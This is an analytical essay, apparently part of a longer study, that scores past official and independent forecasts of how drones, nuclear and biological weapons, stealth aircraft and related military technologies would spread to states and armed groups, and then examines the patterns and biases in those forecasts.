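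With drones, Iran could make the bases that supported the American and Israeli bombing dangerous and expensive to run, but it could not stop the bombing or control the war. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, Boot reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, and he faults the United States for its poor defences against cheap drones.

### Were the sceptics asked the wrong question?

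One defense of the 2014 and 2016 forecasts is that they concerned large drones and were right about them, and there is good evidence for this. The Houthis shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks in spring 2025, a loss of more than $200 million. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a mid-sized drone, did well in Ukraine in the first weeks of the invasion but much less well once Russia had organised its air defences. No armed group has built anything like the satellite network used to operate the Predator.

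The sceptics underestimated how far even large drones would spread among states. The Gillis pointed out in May 2016 that Turkey had not yet produced its own version of the Predator. But Turkey's smaller TB2 had already fired guided weapons in tests, and Turkey used it in combat later that year. The TB2 sold for around $5 million, flew without a satellite link and went to more than 30 countries. Azerbaijan used it, along with Israeli one-way drones, to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defences in 2020. Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso have all carried out strikes with Turkish or Chinese models. RAND itself changed course in 2018, when its study ordered by Congress warned that the spread of large drones "is accelerating", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*.

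The statement that drone strikes would not proliferate was therefore wrong. The Gillis' narrower claim, about the global distribution of military power, has held up better, because none of these countries became a great power by buying drones. The Gillis and three colleagues later examined Libya, Syria and the Azerbaijani victory (Calcara et al., 2022). They argued that drones had not revolutionised war, because drones had to hide from air defences like any other aircraft, and skill and equipment still decided who won.

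The defence also fails on small drones, because the sceptics did discuss them. RAND's table included model aeroplanes, and the Gillis gave a specific reason for expecting armed groups to prefer other weapons. RAND's error came more from its definition of a drone than from the question it faced. Davis and colleagues counted only aircraft designed to return, and classed one-way types as cruise missiles. This was sensible, because almost anything that flies can carry a bomb into a target, and controlling all such objects would be hopeless. But FPV drones and Shaheds are both one-way weapons, and they have done most of the damage since 2022. A drone that doesn't have to return doesn't need control of the sky, so the study's main argument against it is much weaker.

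The test for a transformative weapon, whether it would give a decisive battlefield advantage to the only side that had it, caused a similar problem. A weapon that spreads quickly will tend to fail this test however much it changes the fighting. Small drones reached both armies in Ukraine at almost the same time, so neither gained such an advantage, yet tanks can hardly move near the front in daylight and infantry advance in twos and threes.

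Hammes's forecast was much closer to what happened, but he was partly wrong about the mechanism because autonomy arrived more slowly than he expected. As a result, most small drones still have human pilots, and jamming remains a serious obstacle. Russia planned to recruit students as drone operators but reached only 16 percent of its target over four months, a shortage that would hardly matter if one small unit could launch thousands of drones.

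### State money and countermeasures

Ukraine's drone war depends on governments. At $350 each, 200,000 FPV drones a month cost at least $70 million, excluding pilots' pay. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The European Union disbursed €1.2 billion to Ukraine for drones and missiles in October 2026. Germany had paid for 50,000 drones from the company whose $400 model destroyed the Russian helicopter. Both armies also depend on Chinese parts. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that makes them immune to jamming. When the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to $2,500, Russian units could no longer use these drones on the same scale.

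The Gillis were therefore right that a country needs industry, money and training to fight a war with drones, although Ukraine's industry consists of hundreds of small firms rather than the few aerospace companies they described. An armed group cannot copy that industry. The Islamic State at its peak made about 100 drone bombings a month, while Ukraine uses some 2,000 times as many drones. But even if the group had lost a $1,000 quadcopter in every attack, its campaign would have cost about $100,000 a month. A drug cartel and many rebel movements could afford that, and a campaign of that size is enough to pin down a police force or an isolated garrison.

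Countermeasures also limit armed drones, but their success varies. Ukraine stopped 98 percent of Russia's long-range drones in February 2025 and as few as 80 percent that October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. In the raid of 13 and 14 May 2026, it stopped 1,473 of 1,567 drones, or 94 percent, and the other 94 drones got through. Interceptor drones such as the Sting made about 30 percent of the kills.

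At the front, the RUSI analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The cost of each hit is

cost per hit = c / p

where c is the price of the weapon and p is the share that hit. For a $350 drone with p between 0.2 and 0.4, each hit costs between $875 and $1,750. An Excalibur satellite-guided shell costs roughly $100,000. When Russian jamming cut its success rate from 70 percent to 6 percent, the cost of a hit rose from about $143,000 to $1.7 million. A drone's warhead is much smaller, and a tank may need several hits, but even ten hits cost less than one shell. Jamming can price an expensive weapon out of use, whereas an army can make up for the loss of cheap ones by sending more.

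These defences also require money and trained people. Ukraine has acoustic sensors, jammers, mobile gun teams and thousands of interceptor pilots. Colombian police and Mexican village forces have little of this, so a drone that would probably fail near the Ukrainian front is much more likely to succeed against them.

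## Nuclear, biological and stealth technology: spread that was overrated or did not come

Most forecasters underestimated how far small drones would spread, but for decades officials and scholars predicted many more nuclear states than the world has ever had.

### Forty countries with the means, nine with the weapons

The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy wrote in 1988 that in the next century forty or more countries would have the "technical wherewithal" to build arsenals of a dozen or more atomic bombs within a few years. Nuclear reactors had spread, along with bomb material or the means to produce it. The commission distinguished the ability to build bombs from having them, noting that nearly all countries beyond the five avowed nuclear powers hesitated to build them. It warned only that regional arms races or a long war might undermine that restraint.

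The forecasts were about right on how many countries would be able to build nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, cited estimates that 40 or more had the know-how. But the number of countries that have the weapons has hardly changed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts nine. There were also about nine in 1988, counting Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, which had each secretly built bombs or could soon assemble them. South Africa has since dismantled its six bombs, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their soil back to Russia.

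Earlier forecasters had been less careful. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings paper, surveyed six decades of their work.

| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defense secretary, 1963 | at least eight new nuclear powers within a decade | two: China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s | seven by 1979, counting India |
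| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | as many as 32 by 1995 | eight |
| CIA, 1975 | ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | two built bombs: Pakistan and South Africa |

The main mistake was to assume that countries able to build nuclear weapons intended to build them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it could. Canada was already a counterexample. Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and was hostile to having one. Yet in 1966, after China's first test, Beaton published the forecast of 32.

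Yusuf found that independent experts were more pessimistic about nuclear proliferation than American intelligence until the Chinese test of 1964, after which the two groups were about equally pessimistic. The 1960 intelligence estimate had listed several European countries that would become able to build a bomb, but correctly judged that none of them wanted one. The cause of the exaggeration was therefore not limited to official bodies.

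Intelligence analysts also made the opposite error of expecting a bomb too late. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, they still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. But every country that eventually built a bomb had appeared on at least one forecaster's list, and the forecasters generally also named far too many countries that never built one.

### An attack by the end of 2013

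After the attacks of September 2001, the fear shifted from new nuclear states to terrorists. Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, to examine weapons of mass destruction, a term that covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The commission's *World at Risk* (December 2008) opened with the forecast that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The director of national intelligence endorsed the forecast within a month.

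They had worked for six months and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later gave four reasons for the judgment, in a report card on the government's progress:

1. Direct evidence showed that terrorists were trying to acquire such weapons.
2. The weapons suited their tactics, because a small group could do damage out of all proportion to its size.
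3. Terrorists had shown global reach and the organisation to carry out complex plans.
4. Nuclear material and biotechnology were spreading, so the opportunities were growing.

All four are reasons to worry, but none yields a probability. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* made this complaint within days of the commission's report, and added that one commissioner, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, had a history of such predictions. In 1995 he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade, and in 2004 he called a nuclear attack on America within ten years more likely than not, but neither attack happened.

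The commissioners also undercut their own forecast. In 2008 they accepted the view of officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could then carry out a biological attack with mass casualties, and they warned against exaggerating the threat. Fourteen months later the report card stated that developing and using biological weapons was well within al-Qaeda's "present capabilities", but it cited no new discovery to explain the change.

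Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. No terrorist had used a nuclear weapon or killed large numbers of people with a biological one by the end of 2013, and none has since. But Graham, in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, told the Senate that the prediction also covered chemical and radiological weapons. Another commissioner, Henry Sokolski, said that the government estimate behind the date allowed for "a single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", or for no attack at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing a toxin to President Obama and a senator, but they killed nobody. Most readers took the forecast as one of mass destruction, but it was not useful for that purpose because a single poisoned letter could nearly satisfy it.

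A forecaster who says "more likely than not" may be unlucky, so a single miss proves little. The longer record is more telling. If the chance of an attack in five years is one half and the yearly risk q stays constant, then

(1 − q)⁵ = 0.5

and q is about 13 percent. At that rate the chance of getting through the 18 years since December 2008 without a mass-casualty nuclear or biological attack would be 0.5^(18/5), or about 8 percent. Either the world was lucky, or it became much safer soon after 2008, or the commissioners' estimate was too high for attacks of that kind. The last explanation is the simplest.

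### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

The best evidence that nuclear and biological weapons are hard for nonstate groups to develop comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained scientists, and assets that some estimates put at $1 billion. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released some of the material in Tokyo, but the attacks failed. It also bought a sheep station in Australia, partly to look for uranium, but made no progress toward a nuclear weapon.

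The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and it injured thousands. The two attacks together killed fewer people than the Madrid train bombers did with ordinary explosives.

The commissioners concluded from the cult's failure, despite its money and expertise, that a biological weapon able to kill large numbers is intricate to make and use. In 2011 Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues published a study for CNAS based partly on interviews with imprisoned members. They stressed the importance of hands-on skill, which the cult's scientists could not get from books, and of the way the group was run. The leader gave sensitive work to a small circle of trusted disciples, so secrecy cut the project off from people who might have spotted its mistakes. The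 cult had years to keep trying because the police were slow to investigate a registered religion.

The Islamic State had more people and controlled a large city with a university for three years. It used chemical weapons dozens of times in Iraq and Syria from 2014, after the commission's deadline, but killed few people with them. Quadcopters and car bombs were far more useful to it.

A skilled insider might succeed where Aum failed. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. The Justice Department blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the department was right, the attacker had the ability because a government had trained and equipped him. This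 is why the commissioners worried more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists learning biology.

### Machines that only a few states can build

The 1988 commissioners counted stealth among the most promising American technologies, and here an American lead did last. Stealth designers shape an aircraft and coat it so that little of a radar's energy returns to the receiver. The radar's signal weakens on the way out and the echo weakens again on the way back, so the range R at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its radar cross-section σ, a measure of how large it appears:

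R = k × σ^(1/4)

where k depends on the radar. To cut the range by a factor of ten, a designer has to cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary fighter with a cross-section of 5 square metres at 200 kilometres. It detects a stealth aircraft of 0.0005 square metres at 20. Now suppose that a badly fitted panel adds 0.005 square metres to each. The ordinary fighter becomes visible about 50 metres farther away, which nobody would notice, but the stealth aircraft becomes visible at 36 kilometres instead of 20.

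Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the sceptics about drones, built a general argument on this kind of sensitivity. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argued that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money, and that this outweighs any spread of knowledge through globalisation and computer espionage. Scholars had often assumed that a rising power has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what the leader paid to invent.

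Stealth fighters spread more slowly than dreadnought battleships had a century earlier. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in December 1906, making every earlier battleship obsolete, and Germany had its own ship of the type in service by October 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, although Chinese engineers had the internet, foreign suppliers and, according to American officials, stolen American designs.

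Two reasons for the difference stand out in the Gillis' shorter articles:

- Small faults matter more. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* they cite an error rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of software. The F-35 fighter carries about eight million lines, so at that rate its programmers would have to find and fix some 47,000 defects. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) they add that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with a single engine. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force with 100 such aircraft, each flying 200 times a year, would lose 20 a year.
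- Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and could not fully write it down. They quote Ashton Carter, a later defense secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Modern fighter engines are an example of military technology that has not spread widely. The gas inside them is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades it drives, so the maker has to grow each blade as a single crystal and run cooling air through it. Only companies in the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China make such engines without outside help. India began developing its own, the Kaveri, in the 1980s but has never equipped a fighter squadron with it.

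Ballistic-missile submarines are rarer still. The United States first sent one on patrol in 1960, and only Russia, Britain, France, China and India have since put nuclear-powered ones to sea. Even the United States, an experienced builder, is about 17 months late with its next class, according to Kristensen and Korda, and its navy may have to extend the lives of up to five old boats.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley objected that governments also slow the spread of military technology with export controls and patents, which they would hardly need if complexity alone were enough. He also pointed out that the Gillis say little about arms sales. About 20 countries have bought or ordered the F-35, so stealth has spread widely among American allies without any of them having to copy it.

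The same year the Gillis published, CNAS (2019) warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might be able to match American military technology. China has since built roughly 300 J-20s, replaced their Russian engines with its own and begun flying larger stealth designs, which weakens the Gillis' case. Outsiders cannot measure how visible these aircraft are to radar, however, so the gap in quality may still be large. Complexity seems to delay a determined great power by a decade or more, which is not permanent but is much longer than Germany needed.

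No armed group has any of these machines, and no serious forecaster predicted that one would, but cruder related technology has spread. UN experts found that Houthi cruise missiles fly on small jet engines that resemble a Czech design. Since the 1990s, cocaine smugglers have built boats that travel almost submerged, and in July 2025 Colombia's navy seized an uncrewed one fitted with a Starlink antenna.

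### What separates these technologies from phones and drones

| Technology | Needs scarce material | Needs rare skill in the user's own organisation | Large civilian market for related products | Control by treaty, export law or police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | yes | yes | power reactors | strong |
| Biological weapons able to kill large numbers | no | yes | biotechnology | treaty without inspections |
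| Stealth aircraft | special coatings | yes | little | strong |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | reactor fuel | yes | little | strong |
| Fighter engines | special alloys | yes | airliner engines | strong |
| Phones and small drones | no | no | enormous | weak |

Scarce material is much of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread to nonstate actors. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature, and the plants that make them are large enough for satellites to see. *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009), a commission's progress report, contrasted this with biology, where the starting materials occur naturally and no large plant is necessary, and took the contrast as a reason to expect a biological attack. But if materials were the main obstacle, the attack should have come by now, so skill probably matters more than the report allowed.

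The lack of a civilian market only partly explains why these technologies have not spread. Airlines buy thousands of jet engines a year, and biotechnology is a huge industry, yet neither fighter engines nor effective biological weapons have spread to small groups. Phones have spread even though they are hard to make. Only a few companies can produce their most advanced chips, which are probably as hard to copy as a turbine blade.

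The difference is that phone companies sell the finished product, so the buyer needs almost none of the skill required to make it. This is also why Afghan fighters could use Stinger missiles that they could never have built. A technology that is hard to make will still spread if somebody sells or gives away a version that is easy to use, but nobody sells finished nuclear bombs. The closest case was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold uranium-enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya paid for much of a bomb programme, could not make it work and gave it up in December 2003. The same reasoning is behind current worries that AI could supply some of the missing skill in biology.

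Treaties can also reverse a spread that has already begun. The 1988 commissioners expected many lesser powers to have chemical weapons in their arsenals. Instead, nearly every country joined a treaty banning them, which took effect in 1997, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 after gassing hundreds of people near Damascus, kept some of its weapons. The commissioners made the same forecast about missiles, which no such treaty bans, and missiles spread much as predicted.

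### Did the warnings prevent what they forecast?

Governments arguably listened to the nuclear forecasters. McNamara's 1963 memorandum to Kennedy compared the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a ban on testing, so it was partly an argument for the ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that August. After China's test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, what to do. Its January 1965 report called for working with Moscow against the spread and for both superpowers to rely less on nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Lewis judged in Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) that the Gilpatric report arguably changed American policy for good. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, opened for signature in 1968.

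American officials also intervened in particular countries. South Korea and Taiwan were on the CIA's list of ten in 1975. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium extraction plant in 1976, and Taiwan closed its weapons programme in 1988. Taiwan did so after one of its senior scientists, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. These interventions meet the test that somebody acted on a warning, though the officials relied more on intelligence about actual programmes than on predictions of how many states would have bombs.

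But the warnings do not explain all the restraint. American promises to defend West Germany, Japan and other allies predated the forecasts of the 1960s, and the 1960 intelligence estimate had already cited them as a reason allies would hold back. Sweden, which had no such promise, gave up its bomb programme largely because of domestic opposition and cost. The forecast numbers were therefore too high partly because they were wrong when made and partly because policy then limited the spread, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

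The 2008 commissioners have a weaker claim that action prevented the attack they forecast. Their forecast was conditional on the world failing to act. In January 2010, the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and said the risk had kept growing. By the commission's own account, the condition was being met, yet the attack did not come.

The restraint on nuclear weapons may not last. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits treaties, American commitments to allies and tough penalties with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, but gives new reasons to doubt that these will keep working. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that a dispute over Iran kept members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from reaching agreement at their May 2026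 conference, their third failure in a row to agree. By November, months after the American and Israeli attack, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Forecasters have predicted such a chain reaction in the Middle East since the 1970s.

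## Do the errors form a pattern?

Forecasters expected too many nuclear states and too few rebels with drones, so judging official forecasting requires counting errors in both directions. The table below scores the forecasts on the four questions set out at the start. "Too high" means the forecaster expected more advantage or spread than occurred, and "too low" means the forecaster expected less. "Partly" marks an answer that was half right or very vague. A dash marks a forecast whose main findings gave no clear answer.

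The first 24 rows are official assessments since 1987. They leave out the nuclear forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s and documents that mostly described what had already happened. The last ten rows are forecasts that people published in their own names or through think tanks.

| Forecast | Technology works | Advantage to leading states | Spread to other states | Spread to groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
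| Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy on precision weapons (1988) | right | too low | right | — |
| Herzfeld's working group (1988) | — | too low | too high | — |
| Krepinevich for the Office of Net Assessment (1992) | right | too low | partly | — |
| Hundley for DARPA (1999) | — | too low | — | — |
| Pentagon officials on degrading GPS (1995) | right | too high | too low | too low |
| RAND on GPS (1995) | right | right | too low | partly |
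| National Research Council on GPS (1995) | right | right | too low | partly |
| Office of Technology Assessment on news satellites (1987) | right | right | right | partly |
| Clinton's satellite imagery directive (1994) | right | right | right | — |
| RAND on commercial imagery (2001) | right | — | right | right |
| RAND on public maps and terrorists (2004) | — | — | — | right |
| *Joint Vision 2010* and *2020* (1996, 2000) | partly | too high | right | partly |
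| *Network Centric Warfare* (1999) | partly | too high | partly | partly |
| Arquilla and Ronfeldt on netwar (1996, 2001) | right | too low | — | right |
| National Research Council on encryption (1996) | right | right | — | right |
| FBI director Freeh on encryption (1990s) | right | too low | — | right |
| *New World Vistas* (1995) | right | — | — | — |
| Hart–Rudman commission staff (1999) | partly | partly | — | too low |
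| *Global Trends* (1997, 2000, 2004) | right | too low | — | right |
| *Global Trends 2025* (2008) | right | — | — | right |
| Army analysts on phones (2008) | right | — | — | partly |
| RAND on armed drones (2014) | right | right | too low | too low |
| Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy on nuclear and chemical weapons (1988) | right | — | partly | — |
| Graham and Talent's commission on terrorism (2008) | — | — | — | too high |
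| *Independent:* Perry (1991) | right | right | — | — |
| Nye and Owens (1996) | right | partly | — | — |
| Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) | partly | too high | — | — |
| Hammes on networks (1998) | — | right | — | right |
| Brookings critique of the revolution in military affairs (late 1990s) | right | right | — | right |
| CSBA essay (1999) | — | too low | — | — |
| Allison on nuclear terrorism (1995, 2004) | — | — | — | too high |
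| Watts on precision strike (2013) | right | — | right | partly |
| Gilli and Gilli on drones (2016) | right | right | too low | too low |
| Hammes on drones (2016) | partly | right | — | right |

### Counting the errors

The thesis alleges that forecasters overrated leading states' advantage and underrated the spread of technology to small groups. Of the official forecasters, only the Pentagon officials who defended the degraded GPS signal made both mistakes outright.

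Of the 24 assessments, seven underrated leading states' advantage and three overrated it, which is evidence against the claim that official bodies tend to overrate it. Four of the seven underestimated how long the American lead in precision weapons would last. The 1988 commissioners, for example, predicted on their first page of findings that lesser powers would acquire advanced weapons and so reduce "the relative advantages of both U.S. and Soviet forces". The other three underrated how well governments would cope with networked groups and citizens.

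Whether official bodies underrated the spread to small groups depends on how one counts assessments that gave no answer. Three assessments put the spread too low outright, seven got it right, six described such users vaguely or were half right, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out a group is an error only if the spread to that group happened. Six of the seven missing answers therefore count as errors, while the seventh left out terrorists with nuclear bombs, a spread that did not happen. Adding those six and the six vague or half-right assessments to the three outright errors gives 15 of 24, or 63 percent.

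Dropping the contrary cases makes the thesis look much stronger. If a historian leaves out the seven forecasts that correctly predicted the spread and the two about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, all 15 that remain underrated small groups, but only because the historian removed the rest. The share that overrated leading states' advantage also rises, from one in eight to one in five.

The choice of technology matters almost as much:

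| Official assessments of | Number | Overrated states' advantage | Underrated states' advantage | Underrated spread to groups, outright | Same, counting silence and "partly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Satellite navigation and imagery | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Networks and encryption | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Phones and drones | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
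| All | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 15 |

From precision weapons alone, one would conclude that forecasters always overlooked armed groups and underrated the American lead, but those who wrote about networks were divided on both points.

The independent forecasters did about as badly as the official ones. Six of the ten underrated the spread to small groups, again counting silence and "partly" answers. This makes it hard to blame the errors on something peculiar to official bodies, although the independent forecasters were not fully independent. The four who gave no answer were Perry, Nye and Owens, Cebrowski and Garstka, and CSBA, and all of them had worked for the Pentagon or still did.

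### What the systematic studies measured

Two studies checked forecasts of military technology more formally. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched for 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. Kott was the chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They found five works specific enough to test: a magazine article, a CSBA report, the findings of an Army project, a Brookings book and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

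Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements, including the prediction that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). At least four scientists scored each statement, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements. A statement counted as true if a technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

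| Kind of technology | Statements | Average score | At least half true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, command systems | 38 | 0.87 | 36 |
| Physical: weapons, protection, vehicles and aircraft | 43 | 0.65 | 30 |
| All | 81 | 0.76 | 66 |

If the two kinds of technology were equally easy to forecast, a gap as wide as the one in the last column would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. Forecasters did best on sensing, averaging 0.95. They did worst, averaging 0.50, on weapons fired at targets in plain view, a category that included lasers and electromagnetic guns.

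The 1988 commissioners' forecasts show the same contrast. The commissioners named microelectronics and directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or other beams, as the main drivers of military technology over the next twenty years. They were right about microelectronics, but in 2008 no army had a beam weapon in wide service.

The average of 0.76 depends on a generous test. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead came true. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, or within six years for a forecast made 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020. Their test was harsher in one respect, because they removed the forecasters' conditions and treated "possible, if research succeeds"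 as a plain prediction.

Kott's later article, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), argued that the performance of weapons is predictable too. It compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by the energy each could direct at a target per unit of time, relative to its weight. Since the 1830s this measure has doubled about every 15 years, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 in twenty years. A planner can use the trend to estimate roughly how much firepower a future tank will have, but not to predict who will own one.

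The accuracy study did not measure ownership either. Kott and Perconti told their assessors to count a technology as available "regardless of which country's military had access" to it. The 1996 magazine article predicted that front-line troops would have palm-sized drones that could send back pictures from several hundred yards ahead. An assessor had to judge only whether such drones existed, not whether insurgents would have them. The study therefore tests only the first of the four questions, on which the official assessments in the scoring table also did well. Of the 20 that gave an answer, 17 were right and none was simply wrong.

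The study also left out technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a profound limitation and consider failing to predict a technology as serious as making a false prediction. The gap matters a great deal here because the most common fault in the scoring table is failing to mention small groups.

The Brookings book was by Michael O'Hanlon, who set out in 2000 to show that talk of a revolution in military affairs was exaggerated. He later checked his forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He had sorted 29 areas of technology by how fast he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant about 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do things they could not even attempt before. He predicted revolutionary change in only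 two areas, computer hardware and computer software. He rated eight areas high and 19 moderate.

In 2018 O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. He left 19 of his 29 ratings unchanged but revised all eight of his "high" ratings, raising robotics to revolutionary and lowering the other seven, which included chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, to moderate. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. Rating all 29 areas "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, against O'Hanlon's 19. But it would have missed all three areas he rated revolutionary, which planners most need to know about, so a count of correct ratings is a poor measure of a forecast's value.

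O'Hanlon also admitted that he had underestimated how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them. He thought this vulnerability might be the most consequential development of the period. He attributed both errors to examining technologies one at a time. Robotics advanced because small computers, sensors and other parts improved together, and because the wars after 2001 gave American forces urgent reasons to combine them.

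O'Hanlon's ratings describe the pace of change, not who benefits from it. His closing discussion mentions terrorists with encryption, extremists who recruit through social media and insurgents whose navigation aids let them improvise precision strikes, but none of this affects the ratings. The two studies also overlap, since 33 of the 81 statements that Kott and Perconti tested appear in O'Hanlon's book.

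### Sponsors and their questions

One explanation for the neglect of small groups is that sponsors ask about rival states, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The Pentagon or a body working for it produced five of the six official assessments that gave no answer about a spread that later happened. The 1988 commissioners opened their analysis with Japan, China and the Soviet economy. They did well on part of it, writing that China might have the world's second or third largest economy by 2010, the year it became the second largest. The National Intelligence Council, whose task was to describe the world as a whole, paid much more attention to terrorists and criminals.

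The explanation does not cover every case. In 2014, RAND's drone researchers studied who would get armed drones and considered hobby aircraft, but still reached the wrong conclusion about armed groups. T. X. Hammes made two of the best forecasts in the table, the first as a Marine officer and the second while working for a Pentagon university.

### Optimism and self-interest

Herbert Lin argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that American military institutions expect too much of new technology in the short run, for psychological, cultural and organisational reasons. People under pressure settle on the first encouraging evidence and demand much stronger proof of bad news. Officers learn a "can-do" attitude, which makes doubts about a programme sound like defeatism. Programme managers compete for money, and being candid about problems may get their programme cancelled.

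One of his examples is the rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years and cancelled it in 2021 because its barrels wore out, it fired slowly and it needed a lot of electricity. Another is Future Combat Systems, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors, on which the Army spent at least $19 billion before cancelling it. The scoring table omits failed weapons like these, so it makes official forecasters look better at predicting what will work than they were.

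Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage because the enemy will not respond. In the early 1970s American officials expected to keep their lead in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which carried more warheads than the American ones because they were larger. This is the overconfidence that the thesis alleges.

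Yet official assessments since 1987 underrated the advantage of leading states more often than they overrated it. General optimism cannot explain this pattern, but self-interest fits better. All three assessments that overrated the advantage came from Pentagon bodies that were running or promoting the system in question. Some of the gloomiest came from groups with their own aims, such as Herzfeld's group, which sought more money for defence science, and the FBI, which sought access to encrypted messages. Lin uses the term strategic misrepresentation for distorting a forecast to win approval or funding, and adds that a manager may sincerely believe the distorted version. He applies the idea to optimism, but an alarming forecast can also win funding.

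Lin reconciles short-run disappointment with long-run success by citing Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He gives GPS as an example, but it supports only the second half of the law because its early reviewers were too pessimistic. In 1977, congressional auditors complained that nobody had formally established a need for it.

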